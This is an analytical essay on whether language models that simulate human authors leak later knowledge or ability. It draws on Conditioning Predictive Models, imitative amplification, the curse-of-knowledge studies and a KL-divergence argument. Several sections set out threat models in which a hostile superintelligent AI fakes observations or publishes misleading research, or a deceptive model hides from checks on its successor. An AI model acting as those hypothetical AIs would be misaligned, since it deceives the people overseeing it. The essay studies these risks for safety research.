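# Whether Knowledge Leakage Defeats Capability Limits Set by Having Models Simulate Humans

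## Predicting a person with a model that knows more than they did

A language model is a program that estimates which text comes next. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing. For each passage the program assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure then adjusts its internal numbers so that the token that really followed gets a higher probability next time. Over a whole document the estimates multiply:

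$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

To generate text, the program draws a token from its estimate, appends it and repeats. This training favours text that matches what people wrote, errors included, whether or not it is true or useful.

That indifference suggests a way to limit what a model produces. If a model predicts a particular person's writing well, asking it for that person's writing should return roughly what they would have written, without facts they never learned or work beyond their ability. Several AI safety proposals depend on this to get help from a powerful model while keeping its output within human ability. But the model's training data contain far more than the person ever knew.

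### How a prompt picks out an author

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) works out the idea in detail. It treats a language model as a predictive model, one that estimates which text would come next in its data, given the text so far. It compares the data to the picture from a camera. Things happen, people write about some of them, part of that writing reaches the internet, and someone scrapes and filters it. To predict the resulting text well, a model must represent something about who is writing, when, and what had happened by then, all of which it has to infer from the text.

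Conditioning means restricting such a model to continuations of a given context. If $s$ stands for a possible situation behind the text, the prediction is an average over situations, weighted by how well each one fits the prompt:

$$p(\text{text}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_s p(\text{text}\mid s,\text{prompt})\;p(s\mid\text{prompt})$$

Suppose the prompt is the top of a letter, with a Berlin address, a date in November 1900, a greeting to a colleague, and a first sentence about the planet Mercury. The model's training data include many textbooks on general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The letter should still not draw on the theory, just as it should not draw on the model's knowledge of Portuguese. In most situations that fit the prompt, the writer is a physicist in 1900, who could not have known the theory.

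The physicist could write about a puzzle in Mercury's orbit. The planet's closest point to the Sun moves forward by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory allows. Urbain Le Verrier had reported an excess in 1859 and attributed it to unseen matter near the Sun, perhaps a planet, which he named Vulcan. Nobody had convincingly found such a planet. A good prediction of the letter would leave the puzzle unsolved, because the physicist had not solved it.

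The physicist here is the simulated author, the person whose text the user wants. The prompt does not guarantee that the model predicts this author, because a date at the top of a page is only evidence of when the text was written, and a historical novelist could type the same date. Hubinger and colleagues call such prompts observation conditionals, because a user can condition on a document bearing a date but not on the date being true. They use OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to show how much a small cue matters. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model continued with a text explaining that no single solution exists. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the continuation was at least written as a solution.

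One proposed remedy is to tag every training document with its date and web address, so that a prompt can use the tag. A tag can also be wrong, but it is harder to confuse with a line of fiction. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower body of text, can also condition a model. For the Berlin letter, that text might be a few thousand letters by German physicists of the 1890s.

All this applies most directly to a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Developers make the chat assistants that most people use by post-training a base model, which means training it further to follow instructions, please raters or solve tasks. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that the first stage teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic, which published their essay,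 adds that post-training promotes responses in which this character is knowledgeable. If this is right, someone who asks a chat assistant for the Berlin letter gets a well-informed present-day character's impression of a physicist, which may differ from a prediction of what the physicist would have written. Hubinger and colleagues think many fine-tuned models may still count as predictive, but they are unsure about models trained on human ratings.

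### Knowing and being able

The hoped-for capability bound combines two claims, either of which can fail while the other holds. The first, the knowledge limit, is that outputs contain only what the simulated author could have known. The second, the ability limit, is that outputs are no more skilled than what the simulated author could have produced.

Chess shows the difference between limiting a model's knowledge and limiting its ability. A novice can know every rule and still play badly. If a model playing as that novice finds a deep winning combination, it has used no fact that the novice lacked, so the knowledge limit holds but the ability limit has failed. The same can happen in the physicist's letter if the model computes, on one page and without error, the pull of the other planets on Mercury's orbit, which took Le Verrier years. Every method in the letter dates from before 1900, but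 no physicist wrote such letters. The knowledge limit fails instead if the letter is clumsy and badly argued but mentions the eclipse measurements of 1919.

Hubinger and colleagues write that a model that predicts only present-day text will produce only what a present-day author could plausibly write, even if it has the capacity to perform the task at a superhuman level. They list this as a drawback because it leaves useful capability unused, but it is an advantage for someone who wants to limit the ability the model displays.

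The knowledge limit concerns what the author *could* have known, which takes some historical research to establish. In 1898 Paul Gerber, a schoolteacher in Pomerania, published a theory in which gravity travels at a finite speed, and he derived from it the right value for Mercury's excess motion. Later physicists rejected the derivation, but a Berlin letter of 1900 that contains the correct formula does not necessarily draw on later knowledge, because its author might have read Gerber.

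### Leakage with and without a trace

Leakage occurs when knowledge that the simulated author lacked influences the output. It is explicit when that knowledge is visible in the text. For example, if the physicist recommends Einstein's paper of November 1915, any reader who can check the dates can spot the error and remove it.

Implicit leakage is visible only in results. Suppose the prompt has the physicist put odds on the rival explanations of Mercury's motion, and the letter gives 5 per cent to an unseen planet, 15 per cent to a cloud of dust and 80 per cent to a flaw in Newton's law. A bold physicist of 1900 could have held those views, so one such letter proves little. But if the model writes a hundred letters on a hundred open questions of 1900, and the odds lean towards the eventual answer far more often than real physicists' forecasts did, then later knowledge is shaping the odds,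 even if no sentence contains anything a physicist of 1900 couldn't have written. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in current models, whose written reasoning appeared free of later knowledge while their forecasts stayed too accurate.

So an editor who removes anachronisms makes the letter look right, but its judgments are still as well informed as before. To detect the leaked knowledge that remains, an evaluator needs many questions with known answers and a standard for how well a forecaster without that knowledge would have done on them.

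### The same difficulty in people

People also find it hard to set aside what they know when judging what someone less informed would think. Psychologists and economists have studied this for decades and call it the "curse of knowledge". It even affects people's judgments about what they themselves used to think. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes an experiment in which people estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's upcoming visit to the Soviet Union. When asked to recall their estimates after learning what had happened, they remembered them as closer to the actual outcomes than they had been.

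Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, stated the problem in a form that also fits language models. Let $X$ be the quantity to forecast, $I_0$ the information of the less-informed person and $I_1$ that of the better-informed one, who knows everything in $I_0$ and more. Probability theory then requires

$$E[E(X\mid I_0)\mid I_1]=E(X\mid I_0)$$

In words, the better-informed person's best guess at the other's forecast is simply that forecast, with the extra information playing no part. A model that predicts the Berlin physicist faces the same demand. To measure how far people fall short, the economists supposed that the better-informed person's estimate lands between the two forecasts:

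$$\text{estimate}=w\,E(X\mid I_1)+(1-w)\,E(X\mid I_0)$$

The value of $w$ is 0 when there is no curse of knowledge and 1 when people behave as if everyone shared their knowledge. If the uninformed group forecast $2.00, the actual figure was $3.00, and an informed person guesses that the group forecast $2.50, then $w$ is 0.5.

In the first stage, 51 students at the Wharton business school read reports on eight real companies and forecast each one's 1980 earnings per share, earning a dollar for every forecast within 10 per cent of the actual figure. Two months later, two groups of nine students received the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings included. They traded assets that paid out the average forecast of the original 51 students, so knowing the real earnings didn't help to price them, and anyone who let those earnings influence their prices stood to lose money. For a small reward,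 the traders also wrote down their estimates of that average forecast. For comparison, 32 business students in Chicago made the same estimates without trading. All 32 were paid for accuracy, and 13 of them also learned the right answer after each estimate.

Everyone showed some bias towards the figure they were supposed to ignore, and feedback made no detectable difference. The market cut the bias by about half, although the reduction was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies individually. Camerer and colleagues attribute the reduction to the less biased traders, who had a fair idea that they were less biased and traded somewhat more often. As a check, Chicago students who had not seen the 1980 earnings also guessed the first group's forecasts, and they made no systematic error. This suggests that the extra knowledge caused the bias, since the task itself was manageable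 without it.

*The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022) suggests that part of the effect has a cause other than people’s failure to suppress what they know. Students answered 40 trivia questions, saw the correct answers, and estimated what share of other students would know each one without studying. They did this three times. As their own score rose from 43 to 88 per cent, their average overestimate of other students grew from 9 to 12 percentage points. They also became worse at telling hard questions from easy ones, with the correlation between estimated and real difficulty falling from 0.55 to 0.49.

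As the students' own knowledge became a worse guide, they relied on it less and their estimates got noisier. If they had been unable to set that knowledge aside, they should have kept relying on it. In another experiment, with 352 students, Tullis and Feder reduced that reliance deliberately by having half the group make their estimates before answering any questions. Those students were no better at ranking the questions by difficulty. Tullis and Feder suggest that learners lack cues about what novices know, because learning an answer removes their best evidence of how hard it was and nothing replaces it. This explanation covers how people sort hard questions from easy ones. Tullis and Feder say their data cannot settle why people overestimate what others know across the board. The earnings experiment measured something closer to that general pull towards one's own knowledge.

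The human studies are only an analogy for language models, because no person has had comparable training. The students who received feedback on earnings had eight corrections each, whereas a language model receives a correction at every token, over billions of examples. Many of those examples, such as old diaries, newspapers and letters, come from people who knew less than the rest of the collection contains. When the model assigns probability to a word that such a writer would not have used, training lowers that probability. The model also has cues that the trivia students lacked, since spelling, names and the state of a debate all help to date a text and place its author.

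This is a reason to doubt that models must share the human failing, but they may still have it, because training penalizes a rare leak only slightly. If a model gave 1 per cent of its probability to letters nobody could have written in 1900, its training penalty would rise by about 0.01 nats (natural-logarithm units) per letter, which is $-\ln 0.99$. The total penalty for a letter of ordinary length is hundreds of nats.

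Models may also leak for reasons that have no human counterpart. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models speak as game characters who overhear a conversation in a language they do not understand. The open-weight models often let the character repeat what was said, even when they could correctly state that the character had not understood it. Zhang suggests that training on fiction may be the cause. Novels translate foreign speech for the reader and report what the characters missed, so a model trained on them has had much practice continuing scenes from an omniscient point of view. Five of the six proprietary models in the main test rarely leaked, which is evidence against a general inability to keep such knowledge out. The leak rates do not transfer to the Berlin letter, because the hidden fact in these scenes was in the prompt, whereas general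 relativity reaches the letter only through the training data. The explanation about fiction might still apply, since the training data also contain novels set in 1900 by writers who knew how the century turned out.

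## The proposals that rely on predicting humans

Hubinger and colleagues wanted models more capable than those of 2023 to help with hard problems, above all AI safety research. They assumed that nobody would have a reliable way to tell what such a model believes. Under that assumption, they argue, the user's main safeguard is choosing whose writing the model predicts, and the user should always choose a human. Limiting the model's ability was not their goal, but they accept it as a drawback of that choice.

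### Why the author has to be human

Developers often have a model continue a conversation after the label "AI:". If the model is a predictive model, it then predicts what an AI would write, and nobody has shown that what that AI would write is safe. An AI with aims of its own might publish research designed to mislead its readers. A model predicting this AI would produce misleading research too, even without such aims itself.

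A model's guess at what a hostile superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) would write can do harm even if the guess is poor. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a human researcher who tries as hard as possible to act as such an AI would. Nobody should take that researcher's advice, even though the researcher has only human abilities. A cap on the model's ability would therefore not make its output safe if it were predicting what a hostile AI would write.

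The paper judges that text written only by humans, even unusual ones, is probably fairly safe, but it offers no measurement to support this. Readers have long experience of human motives, and a deceitful human can't plan much better than the humans who check the work. Still, people do lie and build weapons, and the paper warns that terrorists could use a predictive model to obtain the design of a virus.

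The paper's running example is safety research. A user describes a researcher starting a project and asks for the report that appears a year later. To write it, the model has to estimate what happened in between, including the failed experiments and changes of mind, and the user gets a year's work in the time the model takes to generate it. In a more modest version, the model repeatedly predicts one researcher who has slept well and is in a good mood. Researchers vary so much from day to day that even a long run of someone's best days could be very useful.

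Training a model to imitate particular people would be similarly safe, but Hubinger and colleagues see no reason to expect the model to become more capable than the people it imitates. A predictive model can also predict people who have never existed, such as a better-organized research team, and so might produce work that nobody in its training data could have done.

### How far a human author can reach

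A prompt set in the present yields only what a present-day author could write, even if the model is more capable. One way around this is to ask for text from the future, such as a 2050 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. It is unclear whether models treat such dates as real. When Hubinger and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic, it often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted under earlier dates. Its answers were erratic. It could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. They tentatively suspect that the model took text about the future for fiction. Training on text in date order, or with date tags, might teach a model to predict forward.

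Even if a model can be made to predict research from 2050, AIs may be writing much of that research by then. To get many years of human work, the prompt has to describe a world in which AI development has stalled. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a disaster that destroys chip factories, or even a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive. The predicted survivors would only have to write down their ideas, which people in the real world could then carry out. But such premises are improbable, and a model given an improbable prompt may predict an answer written by an AI.

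Even if all this works, the output can't exceed what people could do. Hubinger and colleagues call the upper limit "max human", meaning what a group of highly capable people could achieve under ideal conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. This is far above what any individual could do, since a hundred such people would put in 500 years of work between them. If the model were asked for something no conceivable human society could produce, it would almost certainly predict an AI's output, because no human could be the author.

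The paper discusses this ceiling under competitiveness, meaning whether a safe method is powerful and cheap enough for developers to choose it over the alternatives. The authors see restricting predictions to humans as the main way their case for competitiveness could fail. They hope that the first models able to transform the world will still be below the max-human level, and that these models will help enough to make the next, stronger ones safe. The method is therefore temporary, and they say plainly that it does not extend to arbitrarily capable models.

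Requiring a model to simulate humans can also worsen its performance on tasks within human ability. Models solve hard problems better when they write out intermediate steps, and the steps that suit a model may differ from those that suit a person. If the user insists on human reasoning, the model may have to reason in a way it is bad at. If the user instead asks for a human with the model's own strengths and weaknesses, the simulated human starts to resemble an AI. Hubinger and colleagues call this a serious problem and offer only partial remedies. The lost performance gives developers a competitive reason to loosen the human constraint.

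### Asking for less

The remaining option is to ask the model for less. The strictest version treats any request for more than a human would be likely to write as unsafe. The paper's other methods aim to raise the safe limit from what the median human could do towards the max-human level.

Hubinger and colleagues advise users to stay on what they call the capability elicitation frontier, which means asking for as much as the model can do and no more. A more ambitious request makes the model more likely to simulate an AI author, and it doesn't improve the answer because the model is already at the limit of its ability. To find the frontier, they suggest writing prompts that describe increasingly unlikely achievements, scoring the outputs, and stopping when the quality no longer rises. Suppose a request for a competent student's report scores 50 out of 100, a leading laboratory's report scores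 70, and a historic breakthrough also scores 70. The user should then ask for the laboratory's report.

A decision transformer could give users finer control. It learns to predict a reward score first and then the text that earns it, so a user could request a particular score. This resembles a quantilizer, a method for limiting how hard a system optimizes. However, a careless user could easily request a score far above any in the training data.

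The search for the frontier assumes that the prompt controls the quality of the output. If the model leaked ability, the student's report might already score 70, and the search would end at the first entry on the list. For Hubinger and colleagues, that would be a fairly good outcome, because the user would get the model's full ability from a request that a human author easily explains. But a user who chose the student to hold the model to 50 would lose that control.

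### What a leak does to the ceiling and to the author

Leaked knowledge hardly threatens the max-human ceiling. If the Berlin physicist's letter of 1900 uses general relativity, it exceeds what its author could have known but not what humans can know, because a human discovered the theory and thousands of others have learned it. A single leaked fact can break a limit set at one writer in 1900, but breaking the max-human ceiling would take skill beyond that of any group of people. Leakage therefore matters more the tighter the ceiling has to be.

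Predicting a human author is supposed to be safe because of the author's motives, and leaked facts need not change those. Suppose a model simulates a physicist from before Einstein writing to a colleague, and the letter mentions Einstein's theory. The simulated physicist can still have a physicist's motives. But the leak shows that the letter isn't what the physicist would have written, and the argument for safety covers only what he would have written. Something else in the model has shaped the text. If that was a habit learned from historical novels, the influence is still human. If it was the AI character that post-training brings out in a chat assistant, the predicted author is partly an AI, which the proposal was meant to prevent. The leaked fact looks the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

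Hubinger and colleagues write that base models produce a wide variety of text, including things no human would ever say, and that this could be a serious problem for predicting humans. It happens because ordinary prediction training penalizes rare leaks only weakly. Training on human ratings narrows what a model writes. Researchers usually regret this, but Hubinger and colleagues consider whether it might be an advantage here, if the raters' approval matches what humans would write. They treat text no human would write as a general problem of resemblance to humans and do not estimate how often it would occur.

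### Two ways of predicting the past

Leakage undermines a proposal more directly when the proposal relies on the author's ignorance to keep AI out of the predictions, as proposals to predict the past can. Hubinger and colleagues find the past appealing partly because powerful AIs did not exist then. Predicting the past also removes the danger of a self-fulfilling prediction, because a prediction can't change what has already happened. A forecast that a share price will fall may cause the fall if traders sell in response, and a model might come to choose predictions for their effects.

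Developers could train a model only on text up to a chosen date and then ask it about the years since then. For example, a model trained on text up to the end of 2015 could predict what researchers would publish in 2020 if chips became scarce in 2016. It would have no record of the real 2016 to confuse with the imagined one. This is true ignorance, meaning that the training data never contained the information. The drawbacks are a smaller body of training text and a short span of years to ask about. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could collect data sets now that are large enough to train strong models later, which is one motive for building period models.

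Even this model would have one clue about the future, its own existence. If it represented facts about its own size and design, it could infer that someone went on to build a powerful model. It might then predict a future that contains such a model, whatever premise the user chose.

The alternative is to train on all the available text and condition on an earlier date, which lets the user start the imagined history much further back. Hubinger and colleagues find this very promising if models generalize well, because simulated researchers could work for decades in a world without AI. But it requires simulated ignorance, meaning the model has to write as if it lacked information that was in its training data.

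Hubinger and colleagues consider a model trained on text up to 2022 that is given the premise of a nuclear war in 2020. Two years of its training text come from a world without that war. The model might continue as though the war had happened. It might also treat the premise as fiction, or as a sign that a deceptive superintelligence has tampered with the evidence. They also warn that the model may fall back on "what it already knows in fact happened", so users could make only very minor changes to history.

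Suppose a user specifies that an earthquake in 2016 destroys the main chip factories, then asks for the next 15 years of computer science. In the real 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If the simulated researchers publish it on schedule and train large models on chips they no longer have, real history has leaked into the imagined one. AI-written text may soon follow, so that by 2030 a world meant to have only human authors also has AI authors. The safety of the output therefore depends on the knowledge limit here, whereas a leak about the 1919 eclipse would make the physicist's letter unreliable as history but leave its simulated author human.

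In 2023 Hubinger and colleagues asked, as an open problem, how well models handle premises that contradict their training data. They proposed changing the number of spatial dimensions to seven in a passage from an electromagnetism textbook and seeing how the model continues it. The model might write science fiction, or correct physics for seven dimensions. If it continued as the original textbook does, that would show that remembered text had overridden the premise.

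### Trees of simulated humans

An older proposal, imitative amplification, uses many simulated humans at once. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes it as a loop. A person receives a question and may put smaller questions to a model $M$ before answering. The person and the model together form the amplified system $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$. Developers then train the model to imitate the answers of that system, give the improved model to the person, and repeat:

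$$M_{k+1}\approx \mathrm{Amp}(M_k)$$

With perfect training, the loop would settle on a model that equals its own amplified version, $M^*=\mathrm{Amp}(M^*)$. Paul Christiano named this end point HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and pictures it as a huge tree of people who consult one another. For example, a person who is asked whether a long safety report is sound might give each chapter to a different person, who gives each section to someone else. If each person above the bottom level consults ten others and the tree has three levels below the top, it contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 people. Reaching the end point exactly would take unlimited data, training time and model size, so developers could only approximate it.

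The tree should solve problems that no person in it could solve alone. The ability limit therefore applies to individual members, and the tree as a whole can be much more capable. Safety again comes from human authors, since every step in the ideal tree is a human judgement and the developers choose and instruct the humans. They need people who can break a question they can't answer into easier ones, and who won't pass on anything harmful. Hubinger requires this only of the people whose answers serve as training data. He grants that members of the tree could carry out a harmful policy by accident or on purpose. The tree might also be too weak if some problems need a sudden insight that nobody can divide into parts.

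Amplification also needs the model to answer as the person would, and leakage can interfere with that. A simulated person with leaked ability may directly answer a question that the real person would have split into smaller ones. The answer may be better, but it lacks the intermediate steps that others could have checked, and it relies partly on the model's own judgement. Each round of training uses answers from the round before, so the next model learns to imitate this answer as if it were human work.

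Hubinger expects a related gap even without leakage. The trained model may become stronger than the system it imitates if it finds a more compact way to do the same work, and the method is practical only if the model does find one. He therefore has a person, aided by the latest model, check its successor for deception and other dangerous behaviour. He doubts that this check would catch a model that was already good at hiding its deception.

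By 2023 Hubinger and colleagues were pessimistic about combining amplification with predictive models. Training a model on its own answers makes it more likely to predict AI-written text, because those answers were written by an AI. It also leads the model to predict itself, so several different answers may each be correct just because the model gives them. Only one result would be consistent if every question were divided into strictly easier ones, but people can't always do that. One alternative is to run many short predictions in parallel, with none using another's result. This keeps each request plausible, but someone has to divide the problem in advance, and in each extra run the model may predict an AI author.

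### The proposals since 2023

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025), who now leads the alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic (Transformer, *No, alignment isn't solved*), returns to the 2023 argument. He thinks one part of it has held up well, because training on prediction alone has continued to produce predictors rather than agents with their own goals, even as models have grown. He has lowered his estimate of the chance that this stage of training by itself causes a catastrophic problem from 5–10 per cent to 1–5 per cent. This supports treating base models as predictive models, but it doesn't show whether their predictions of a less informed person stay within what that person knew.

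Hubinger's worry about AI authors now takes a new form. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results, and this training selects among the characters a model can play. Hubinger imagines two types of character: AIs of less than human ability, based on those in fiction, and superintelligent AIs, based on the model's guess at how real ones would behave. Either type may be friendly or hostile. A weak model plays a superintelligence badly and earns little reward for it, but as models improve, the superintelligent characters start to earn more reward than the others. All the characters in his example are AIs, whereas the 2023 plan was for the model to play a human.

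He is more worried about long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. A model rewarded enough for succeeding at these might become a coherent agent that pursues its own aims and no longer merely plays a character. Choosing a human author would then offer no protection. In late 2025, he thought training still mostly brought out characters already in the base model.

The 2025 post recommends many lines of research, including methods for inspecting a model's internal workings, supervising systems smarter than their supervisors, and training a robustly good character. None is a scheme for having models predict humans. The post keeps amplification only as the general aim of strengthening human oversight until it can deal with systems smarter than the overseers. Hubinger still wants models to do alignment research, but he now describes an automated researcher that developers must align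 and restrain. The persona selection model that Marks and colleagues published in 2026 also concerns an AI character, the Assistant.

Hubinger does not say why the human author no longer appears, but the 2023 paper contains a likely reason. A model that predicts a helpful human will claim to be human when asked, because a human would. Hubinger and colleagues recognized that this would confuse users and might break a rule then proposed for the EU's AI Act. They suggested having the model predict a human who pretends to be an AI, or using another model to rewrite the answers. Developers instead trained assistants to present themselves as AIs, and that role does not require them to hide any of their knowledge.

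## How later knowledge enters a simulated author's text

Later knowledge can get into the Berlin physicist's letter even if the model predicts perfectly, because some texts that open like his letter have a modern author. It can also get in because the model predicts imperfectly and gives some probability to letters that nobody would write. The finished letters may look the same in both cases, but the two causes need different remedies.

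### When the model predicts a different author

A prompt rarely settles who is writing. A perfect predictor therefore averages over the possible authors, just as it does over situations:

$$P(\text{text}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_a P(a\mid\text{prompt})\,P(\text{text}\mid a,\text{prompt})$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of documents that open like the letter are genuine and 10 per cent are later pastiche, such as pages from historical novels. Now take a phrase that physicists adopted only later, such as "curved spacetime". Say it appears in 20 per cent of the pastiches, because novelists slip or want to give the reader a hint. It also appears in 0.01 per cent of the supposedly genuine letters, because a librarian has misdated one or an editor has added a note. The chance that a letter contains the phrase is then

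$$0.10\times0.20+0.90\times0.0001=0.02009$$

or about one in 50. Once the phrase has appeared, the odds that the author is modern are

$$\frac{0.10\times0.20}{0.90\times0.0001}\approx 222$$

to 1. Before the phrase, the odds were 9 to 1 in favour of the physicist. The model's own output becomes part of the text it must continue, so after this phrase it carries on as the novelist. If a second anachronism is just as likely for each author as the first, its chance has risen from 2 per cent to almost 20 per cent. Leakage feeds on itself.

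If one in ten documents with that opening is pastiche, a perfect predictor will write pastiche one time in ten, so the model has made no error here. The user wanted text by the physicist, but the prompt also fits text by imitators.

A careful novelist causes a harder problem. She avoids every modern phrase, but she knows how the Mercury puzzle ended and may give her physicist a suspiciously good hunch. Avoiding modern phrases also makes the author look more genuine. If a letter has ten places where a novelist would have a 20 per cent chance of slipping, and it contains no slips, the chance that its author is a novelist falls from 10 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. The novelists in that remaining 1.2 per cent are those who leak later knowledge implicitly.

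A better prompt helps a great deal. If 99.9 per cent of matching documents were genuine, the phrase would appear in about three letters in 10,000, and the odds that a letter containing it had a modern author would be only 2 to 1. If the phrase does appear, regenerating from just before it restores the original odds, whereas deleting it from the finished letter leaves the rest of the novelist's work in place.

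It's hard to write a prompt that good. A physicist in Berlin would normally have written to a German colleague in German, so an opening typed in English suggests a translation, and perhaps a novel. Hubinger and colleagues give a similar example in which a model sees video that subtly violates the laws of physics and may conclude that it comes from an animated film. They suggest adding observations that a fake would be unlikely to satisfy. To rule out an April Fools' joke, for example, the user can specify that a textbook was still online on other days and that experts had reviewed it in detail. For the letter, the equivalent might be an archive's catalogue entry and the colleague's reply.

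The model may also identify its input as a prompt. Many documents now online record what people typed into language models, and text with an exact date and a convenient first sentence may resemble those more than it resembles an archival document. The most likely continuation is then more of the prompt or an AI's answer to it. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that users can write prompts that a capable model can't distinguish from real documents, because detecting a fake is often easier than making a convincing one. For instance, anyone can multiply two large primes to confirm a published product, but finding the primes from the product may be impossible in practice. They are more hopeful about a model that detects the prompt but still predicts what would follow if the document were real. They think training could plausibly produce such a model, but they are unsure.

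Having more information can change which explanation a model infers. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a prompt in which Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to be near his family, while a model with the information that he grew up there might infer that there was an earthquake. The same prompt could therefore lead this year's model to simulate one author and next year's model to simulate another, while the user sees only the prompt and the continuation.

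One small observation from GPT-3.5 suggests that a model can change its estimate of the author partway through a text. Given the heading "The future of AI", a version of the model wrote a bland article about jobs and society and ended by stating that an AI writer had written it. When Hubinger and colleagues instead asked for the author before the article, the model named Sophia. The model may have inferred from its own prose that the author was an AI. But they point out that an authorship line so late in an article may itself be typical of AI-written pages, and that this version had gone through further training that may have taught it to call itself an AI.

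### Requests too improbable for a human

A user's request can also lead the model to simulate the wrong author. Suppose the user adds to the Berlin prompt that the letter correctly explains Mercury's orbit by the curvature of spacetime. Perhaps one genuine letter in ten million would do that, compared with one modern pastiche in a hundred. With the same 90–10 split as before, the odds of a modern author are about 11,000 to 1 before the model has written a word. A user therefore can't get Einstein's discovery early by asking the simulated physicist for it, because the model will almost certainly simulate a later author who has read Einstein instead.

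Hubinger and colleagues are concerned with the case where the replacement is an AI. They compare two requests for an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the likeliest players were exceptional humans. By 2022 a strong enough game had almost certainly come from a machine. In general,

$$\frac{P(\text{AI}\mid\text{request met})}{P(\text{human}\mid\text{request met})}=\frac{P(\text{AI})}{P(\text{human})}\times\frac{P(\text{request met}\mid\text{AI})}{P(\text{request met}\mid\text{human})}$$

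Suppose one in 1,000 documents of the relevant kind has an AI author. If a human would meet a modest request one time in 100 and an AI one time in 10, the odds are still about 100 to 1 in favour of a human having written a document that meets it. If a human would meet an ambitious request one time in a million and an AI one time in 100, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of an AI. As AI improves, AIs write more of the text online and can do more that humans cannot. Both changes make an AI author more likely. An early date doesn't remove the problem, because an AI can write a letter today and date it 1900.

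A model can predict text by a superintelligent AI even if its training data contains none. It only has to give some probability to such an AI existing now or soon, and a request that humans would almost never fulfil raises that probability. So Hubinger and colleagues expect models to predict hostile superintelligences before any exist.

They also argue that there is a floor on how improbable a safe condition can be. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model gives to a hostile superintelligence already existing, and let $q$ be the probability of the observation in the prompt if there is none. They assume that such an AI could fake any observation and would know which ones users ask for, so the observation is nearly certain if the AI exists. Then

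$$P(\text{AI}\mid\text{observation})\approx\frac{\pi}{\pi+(1-\pi)q}$$

The chance that the AI is behind the observation passes one half roughly when $q$, the probability of the condition, falls below $\pi$. If $\pi$ is one in 10,000, the chance is 1 per cent when $q$ is one in 100 and 99 per cent when $q$ is one in a million. These figures assume the worst case, in which the AI would almost certainly arrange the observation. If it would do so only one time in 1,000, the threshold for $q$ drops by the same factor, to one in ten million.

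The relevant probabilities are those the model assigns, and users may misjudge them. A model with detailed knowledge of world politics might assign a far lower probability to nuclear war than its users do, which would make the nuclear-war premise dangerous. The scenario also becomes less probable each time users feed one output into the next run. A year's worth of research is less plausible if it appears overnight than if it appears after a year, and ten steps with a probability of one in ten each have a combined probability of one in ten billion.

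A model given the premise that an excellent piece of alignment research exists today could predict a world in which the whole field is further along than it really is. This modest change to the world would explain the research without any hidden AI. Hubinger and colleagues note that it would also limit how improbable the premise is and how strange the model's predictions become.

Nobody has measured any of these quantities in a model, and the floor assumes an AI with nearly unlimited power to deceive. The chess example assumes only that the model has learned who tends to produce which kind of work, which ordinary prediction training teaches.

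### Why training barely punishes a rare leak

Real models are not perfect predictors. To see how much a leak costs in training, let $H$ be the distribution of texts that human authors write, and suppose the model draws from $H$ most of the time. In a share $\varepsilon$ of cases, the leak rate, it draws from some other distribution $B$, made up entirely of texts that no human author in $H$ could have written:

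$$M(x)=(1-\varepsilon)H(x)+\varepsilon B(x)$$

Training scores the model on real documents. For each of those, $B(x)$ is zero and the model's probability is $(1-\varepsilon)H(x)$. The model's average extra loss, compared with a perfect predictor, is the KL divergence from $H$ to $M$:

$$KL(H\,\|\,M)=\sum_x H(x)\ln\frac{H(x)}{M(x)}=-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$$

The content of the impossible texts has dropped out. A letter full of Einstein's equations costs as much as a page of random characters.

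| Leak rate $\varepsilon$ | Extra loss per document (nats) | Extra loss per token, for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.00001 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.0001 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.0007 |
| 99% | 4.605 | 0.0046 |

The last row is correct. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes an image model that draws from a good model 1 per cent of the time and produces something like white noise the other 99 per cent. Its score is worse than the good model's by at most $\ln 100$, or about 4.61 nats per image. The scores of competing models can differ by thousands of nats, even for colour images of only 32 by 32 pixels. A model can therefore score very well on the measure used in training and still produce rubbish almost every time.

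The probability of a leak can also be spread thinly across a text. If the model gives one thousandth of its probability at every token to a word that would leak, this adds about 1 nat to its total loss over a 1,000-token letter. Yet 63 per cent of the letters it writes at that length would contain at least one leak.

The loss is lowest when the leak rate $\varepsilon$ is zero, so training does not reward leaks. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training would eliminate them. But a real model has limited capacity, so reducing leaks competes with other improvements. Cutting the leak rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent lowers the loss by about 0.005 nats per document. If learning to spell the names of German towns would lower it more, training will favour that instead.

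A limited model also has to blend patterns that it can't represent separately. Theis and colleagues show this by fitting a single bell-shaped distribution to toy data that fall into separate clusters. The fit that minimizes the usual training loss stretches to cover all the clusters, so it puts a lot of probability on the empty space between them. Something similar can happen when a language model can't fully separate the physics of 1900 from that of 1920. If it covers both, some of the letters it generates will belong to neither year.

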